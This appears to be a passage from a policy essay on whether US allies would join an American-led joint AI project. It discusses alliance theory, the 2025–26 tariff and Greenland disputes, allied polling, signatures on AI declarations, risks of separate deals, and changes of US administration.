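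American dominance does not by itself prevent such a bargain. Ikenberry argues that a larger gap in power gives both sides more reason to make one, because the strong state has more restraint to offer and the weak states have more to fear without it. His *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* uses the binding effect of institutions to explain why the American alliances outlasted the Soviet threat. *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, by Deudney and Ikenberry, adds that American dominance is "penetrated", meaning that allies can influence American decisions by working inside the country's open political system. Britain did this in October 2026, when its lobbying helped to restore the AI Security Institute's access to American models.

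Snyder and Ikenberry differ most over what happens if Washington refuses to accept binding limits. On Snyder's account, allies that still need American protection will accept worse terms, while on Ikenberry's they will fear domination, avoid commitments they can't reverse and look for other partners. Both could be right, because an ally can accept worse terms now and spend the next decade reducing its dependence on the United States.

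Ikenberry's bargain also assumes that the dominant state wants to preserve its position for a time when it may be weaker. A president who expected AGI to make the American lead permanent would have much less reason to accept restraint. In *Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Walt describes an even less promising partner, a "predatory hegemon" that tries to gain more than the other side from every dealing and would rather see a partner lose than come out ahead of it. In the invented bargaining example from earlier, the United States and the allies each gain 12.5 points from cooperating, so a government that cared only about the difference between the two gains would see no benefit in the deal.

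### The disputes with Europe and Canada

Vice President J.D. Vance set out the new administration's position at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He warned against heavy regulation of AI and of American technology companies, and offered partnership to countries whose rules encouraged AI. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which about 60 countries and organisations supported. Axios treats the speech as the start of a confrontational relationship with the EU.

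On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs of 20% on the EU, 24% on Japan and 25% on South Korea. A week later he suspended the higher rates for 90 days to allow negotiations. In July he threatened the EU with 30%. The EU had prepared to retaliate but did not, and on 27 July it accepted 15% on most goods. Canada retaliated in March and dropped many of its counter-tariffs in September. Both the EU and Canada eventually gave way, as Snyder would expect, but Canada retaliated before doing so, even though it relies on American customers far more than the EU does.

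The dispute over Greenland was more serious because it concerned an ally's territory. Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, which belongs to NATO. On 17 January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with a 10% tariff that would rise to 25% in June and stay in place until the United States had a deal to buy the island. All eight had sent small numbers of troops there. Three of these countries, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, are among the eight allies on MacAskill's list of founders.

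The eight governments issued a joint statement, EU officials discussed retaliating against €93 billion of American exports, and the European Parliament suspended its work on approving the previous summer's trade deal. On 21 January Trump ruled out taking Greenland by force. He dropped the tariff threat the same day, after agreeing with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, on a framework for talks about Arctic security. Denmark kept its sovereignty over the island, and the two sides left it to further talks to decide what the United States would get.

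Europe's united response may have helped, but it is hard to know how much, because American share prices had also fallen sharply and some Republicans in Congress had objected. Denmark feared that the United States would take part of its territory, which is different from Snyder's two fears, that a country's ally will fail to defend it or will drag it into a war. The threatened tariffs would have overridden a trade agreement with the EU that was less than six months old, which should worry any government thinking of relying on American commitments.

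Allies protested again when Anthropic's models were suspended in June, but they did not break with the United States. At the G7 summit that month, Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if they turned off access like a light switch, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Aidan Gomez of Cohere told the leaders that democracies should aim to produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable, so that China would not hold second place. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration less than a week later.

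### What people in the allied countries think

Public opinion has moved against the United States further than government policy has. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, polled 25,949 people in 21 countries in November 2025. In the EU countries it covered, only 16% of respondents described the United States as an ally that shared their interests and values, while 20% called it a rival or an adversary. More called it a "necessary partner" with which their country had to cooperate. The poll preceded the Greenland dispute, so it probably understates the distrust that followed.

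Between January and April 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 28,333 adults in 24 countries to name their country's most important ally and its greatest threat. In South Korea 89% named the United States as the top ally, and in Japan 78% did. In Canada 55% named the United States as the top ally and 59% named it as the greatest threat, so some people evidently gave both answers.

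People can name the United States as their country's main ally without trusting it much. Only about a third of South Koreans in Pew's survey had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs. In the Asan Institute's 2025 poll of 1,000 South Koreans, a record 76% supported their country building its own nuclear weapons. In a postal survey by the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* that spring, 77% did not think the United States would really protect Japan in a crisis, and 15% thought it would.

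Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. This suggests that a joint project would be easier to defend in allied parliaments if Europeans had a visible part in its safety rules. It is weaker evidence of support for technological independence, because people can trust the EU to write rules without having to pay for data centres. None of these polls included a question about whether people would pay higher taxes or accept a weaker model to rely less on American AI.

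In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Georgia, Leppo more directly addresses whether unreliability drives allies away. South Koreans in Leppo's survey trusted an alliance agreement less when the partner was unreliable, and wanted less military integration with it. Leppo also finds that feelings of commitment to an alliance decline when its weaker members try to renegotiate the terms. Allies therefore have another reason to get their rights into the first agreement, since asking for them later could itself damage the alliance.

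Simulations add only a little to this. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Players often reached international agreements but repeatedly had difficulty keeping them in force. But the game is mainly about competition between the United States and China and between AI companies. In the "Day After AGI" exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, participants play senior US officials. A more useful exercise would put people in the eight allied seats and let the American player make each of them a private offer.

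### Who signed what

In late 2026 the allies could choose among several international statements on AI. The United States signed none of those calling for more oversight of frontier models, but it led others on supply chains.

The first oversight statement was the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it by 21 September, and a twenty-first country had joined by the next day. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They also want UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, verify that companies and states follow them, and bring governments together when models become dangerously capable.

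Macron hosted a second group on 9 November. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), governments and companies there promised common methods for testing models, quicker sharing of information about serious incidents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. The companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, also promised ways to shut down the models under their control. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

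The table shows where MacAskill's proposed founders stand, with France added. The September column uses the Finnish list of 21 September.

| Country | Call for control (September) | Paris declaration (9 November) | Pax Silica | San Francisco declaration (15 November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
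| Canada | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| France | No | Yes | Through the EU | No |
| Germany | Yes | No | Yes | Expected to sign |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Expected to sign |
| New Zealand | No | No | No | No |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six Paris signatories, and the Dutch government's version, published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The entries for Germany and the Netherlands in the last column come from Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026), which reported on 16 November that both countries and Sweden were expected to sign within days.

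Five of MacAskill's eight allied founders have signed at least one American-led text and at least one oversight text. Only South Korea has signed American-led texts but no oversight texts, and only Canada has done the reverse. Even South Korea is hardly opposed to oversight, since it hosted the 2024 AI summit where companies made safety commitments that the Paris declaration cites. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September call and the San Francisco declaration.

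The allies seem much more likely to be keeping ties with both camps than to be splitting. Britain, for example, joined the United States in refusing the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. In November 2026 it signed a new Paris declaration without the United States, then signed an American-led one six days later. Stanciuc noted in September that Britain, France and Japan were all missing from the call for control, but all three appeared in Paris seven weeks later. A missing signature may sometimes mean only that a government preferred another host or had not finished checking the text.

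Governments can easily sign every statement while the statements require so little. A joint project would require members to stop training frontier models elsewhere and to commit billions of dollars, so governments could no longer avoid choosing. The texts could also conflict. The September signatories want mandatory testing before release, whereas the San Francisco partners plan a working group on "pro-innovation policy frameworks", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). If American officials used that group to argue against mandatory tests, Australia and Singapore would have to disappoint one set of partners.

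### If Washington dealt with each ally separately

A voting rule that protects the allies as a group can still let the United States divide them. Suppose the United States wants to give American companies early use of each new model and needs votes from five of its eight allies. In invented figures, the United States would gain 12 from the change and each ally would lose 2, or 16 in total, so the members as a whole would be worse off. The United States could win five votes by offering those allies benefits worth 2.1 each, such as lower tariffs, for a total of 10.5. It would then gain 1.5 overall and those five allies 0.1 each, while the other three would lose 2 each.

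The United States could get away with offering much less. An ally that expects five others to accept will suffer the loss whether it agrees or not, so it might accept almost any offer. *Naked Exclusion* (1991), by the economists Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley, describes a similar trap, in which a monopolist keeps out a competitor by signing exclusive contracts with just enough customers. Each customer signs because it expects the others to sign, although they would all be better off if none did.

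Washington already bargains with its allies separately or in small groups. It negotiated separate investment terms with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Greece, Finland and Sweden signed the Pax Silica declaration before the EU could agree on a common position. At the Pax Silica summit in June, it also held a first three-way economic dialogue with Israel and the United Arab Emirates, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). None of this is improper, but each government knows its own terms better than those of the other allies and can't be sure that the others will hold out.

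The Greenland dispute is the best evidence that the allies can stay together. Six EU members, Britain and Norway faced the same tariff threat and responded jointly within a day. But it was an unusually easy case, because the threat hit all eight at once and no government could have traded Greenland for a better deal. If Trump had privately offered Britain an exemption from the tariff and early access to a new model, the joint statement might have had fewer signatures.

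The San Francisco declaration could also make separate deals a little harder. The State Department describes it as giving the coalition "a common baseline", and its five working groups would bring together officials from all ten countries. The participants recognise the importance of addressing economic coercion. They presumably mean Chinese coercion, but the text as the Times of Oman describes it would also let an ally bring up American tariffs. However, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would be signing a text that other governments had already settled with Washington, as usually happens with separate deals.

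The United States has promised South Korea the same chip tariffs it gives any comparable exporter, and a similar rule could give the project's allies stronger protection. The project's treaty could require that any benefit offered to one ally for its vote go to all eight. The purchase in the example would then cost 16.8 instead of 10.5, and the United States would lose by making it. The rule would be hard to enforce when the payment was a quiet assurance about troops or a delayed tariff on cars, but it would at least stop open purchases, which are the ones that make other allies rush to accept.

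Separate deals between the United States and individual allies are probably the most likely way for a joint project to fail, because nobody has to leave or break a promise. The allies would keep their seats and votes, but the United States would win every vote it cared about.

### If the Europeans left and the Asians stayed

In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military command and told foreign troops to leave the country, mainly because he objected to American dominance of the alliance. No other member followed. NATO moved its headquarters to Belgium. France remained a party to the treaty and rejoined the command in 2009. It could safely leave the command because it had built its own nuclear weapons and because West Germany, with American troops on its soil, still stood between it and the Soviet army.

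The equivalent today would be for European members to keep buying American models and attending the meetings while investing in their own AI. This would suit France better than Germany or the Netherlands. European and Asian members could plausibly divide in this way because their interests differ. Japan and South Korea depend on American troops for protection against nearby enemies and have already accepted investment terms that Europe avoided. Their citizens are also far more likely than Europeans are to regard the United States as their country's main ally.

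If Britain, Germany and the Netherlands all left MacAskill's project, the United States would remain with five allies: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Under the same two-thirds rule, it would need the support of three of those five, instead of five out of eight. Three would have to refuse in order to block it, and all five would find it hard to quarrel with Washington for long. The Europeans' departure would therefore remove much of the Asian members' protection. It would also put ASML's machines outside the project, though Washington could still use its export rules to pressure the Dutch government.

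That gives Tokyo and Seoul a reason to help keep Europe in, for instance by supporting a seat for France. Europe also has its own reasons to stay. It still relies on American intelligence and weapons while Russia is fighting in Ukraine. Reiners adds that European governments have become much more worried about China, and that French and German leaders want a trade tool that could close entire markets to Chinese goods. Snyder thought a shared opponent held NATO together through its quarrels. But Reiners also says Europeans may find cheap Chinese open-weight models irresistibly tempting, and a company that uses one has less need of an American project.

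Washington cannot take the Asian partners' loyalty for granted either. In the Philippines, more than 70 organisations have formed a network to oppose the industrial hub that their government agreed to host. Maxwell reports that farmers, students and activists there fear for water and electricity supplies and for the homes of hundreds of Indigenous people. South Korean support for nuclear weapons suggests doubt about whether American protection will last. It therefore seems more likely that partners in both Europe and Asia will gradually lose interest than that Europe will leave completely while the Asian partners stay content.

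### If a new administration changed the terms

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows what can happen to allies when an American president abandons a joint commitment. Britain, France and Germany had helped negotiate it. Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored sanctions that also threatened foreign companies doing business with Iran. The three governments stayed in the agreement and helped create a payment channel, INSTEX, to let trade continue. Large European companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing the American market. INSTEX completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

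An AI project would face the same problem for longer. If the founders signed MacAskill's treaty in 2027 and it ran until 2045, the latest date in his draft, it would have to survive the presidential elections of 2028, 2032, 2036, 2040 and 2044. If, for illustration, each election had an independent 20% chance of producing a president who rejected the terms, the treaty would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting. It would end sooner, and might face fewer elections, if AGI arrived early.

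AUKUS, the agreement to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, has done much better. Australia, Britain and the United States announced it in 2021, and all three have since changed governing party. The Trump administration reviewed the agreement in 2025 and kept it. Australia had promised about $3 billion to expand American shipyards, which gave Washington a reason to continue. But the way AUKUS began also gave other allies a reason to be wary, because Australia cancelled a large French submarine contract to join it and France found out only at the last moment.

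Congress can make it harder for a president to abandon a commitment to allies. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a new law. It could restrict withdrawal from a joint AI project in the same way, though no such law can make an unwilling president share information or respond to allies.

The November 2026 midterms slightly improved the prospects for legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027 (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*). The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that strong AI laws had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Congress could hold hearings on the June order or require the government to notify allies before a suspension. Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto or to approve a treaty,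 which takes two thirds of the senators voting.

Having Democrats in power may not help the allies on every subject. Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, helped introduce the MATCH Act on Dutch and Japanese exports. The Biden administration also divided the allies with a January 2025 rule that gave 18 partners, including only ten of the EU's 27 members, nearly unrestricted access to AI chips. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Reiners partly attributes European support for relying less on the United States to chip controls under both presidents.

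Supporters of the older American approach think it can recover. Philip Gordon, who advised Vice President Kamala Harris on national security, argues in *Don't Give Up on Global Order* that the United States depends on the global order and can restore it. A president elected in 2028 could lift tariffs, guarantee access to models and speak more kindly about Europe. Allies would welcome these changes, but a friendly president cannot guarantee what the next one will do. Allies would remember that Trump returned to office four years after President Biden told them in 2021 that America was back.

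By then the allies may also have made investments they don't want to abandon. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) predicts a world of overlapping regional arrangements and weaker global institutions, and expects the shift to become harder to reverse with time. The agreement between Canada and the EU on shared supercomputers is a small example of such an arrangement. Once researchers, companies and ministries depend on these arrangements, they will lobby to keep them even if Washington becomes a better partner.

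This need not prevent a joint project under a later president, but it would change what the allies asked for. In 2026 the EU's main request was a guarantee of access. Governments that expected American policy to keep changing would put less value on another guarantee and more on a working copy of the model in their own data centres.
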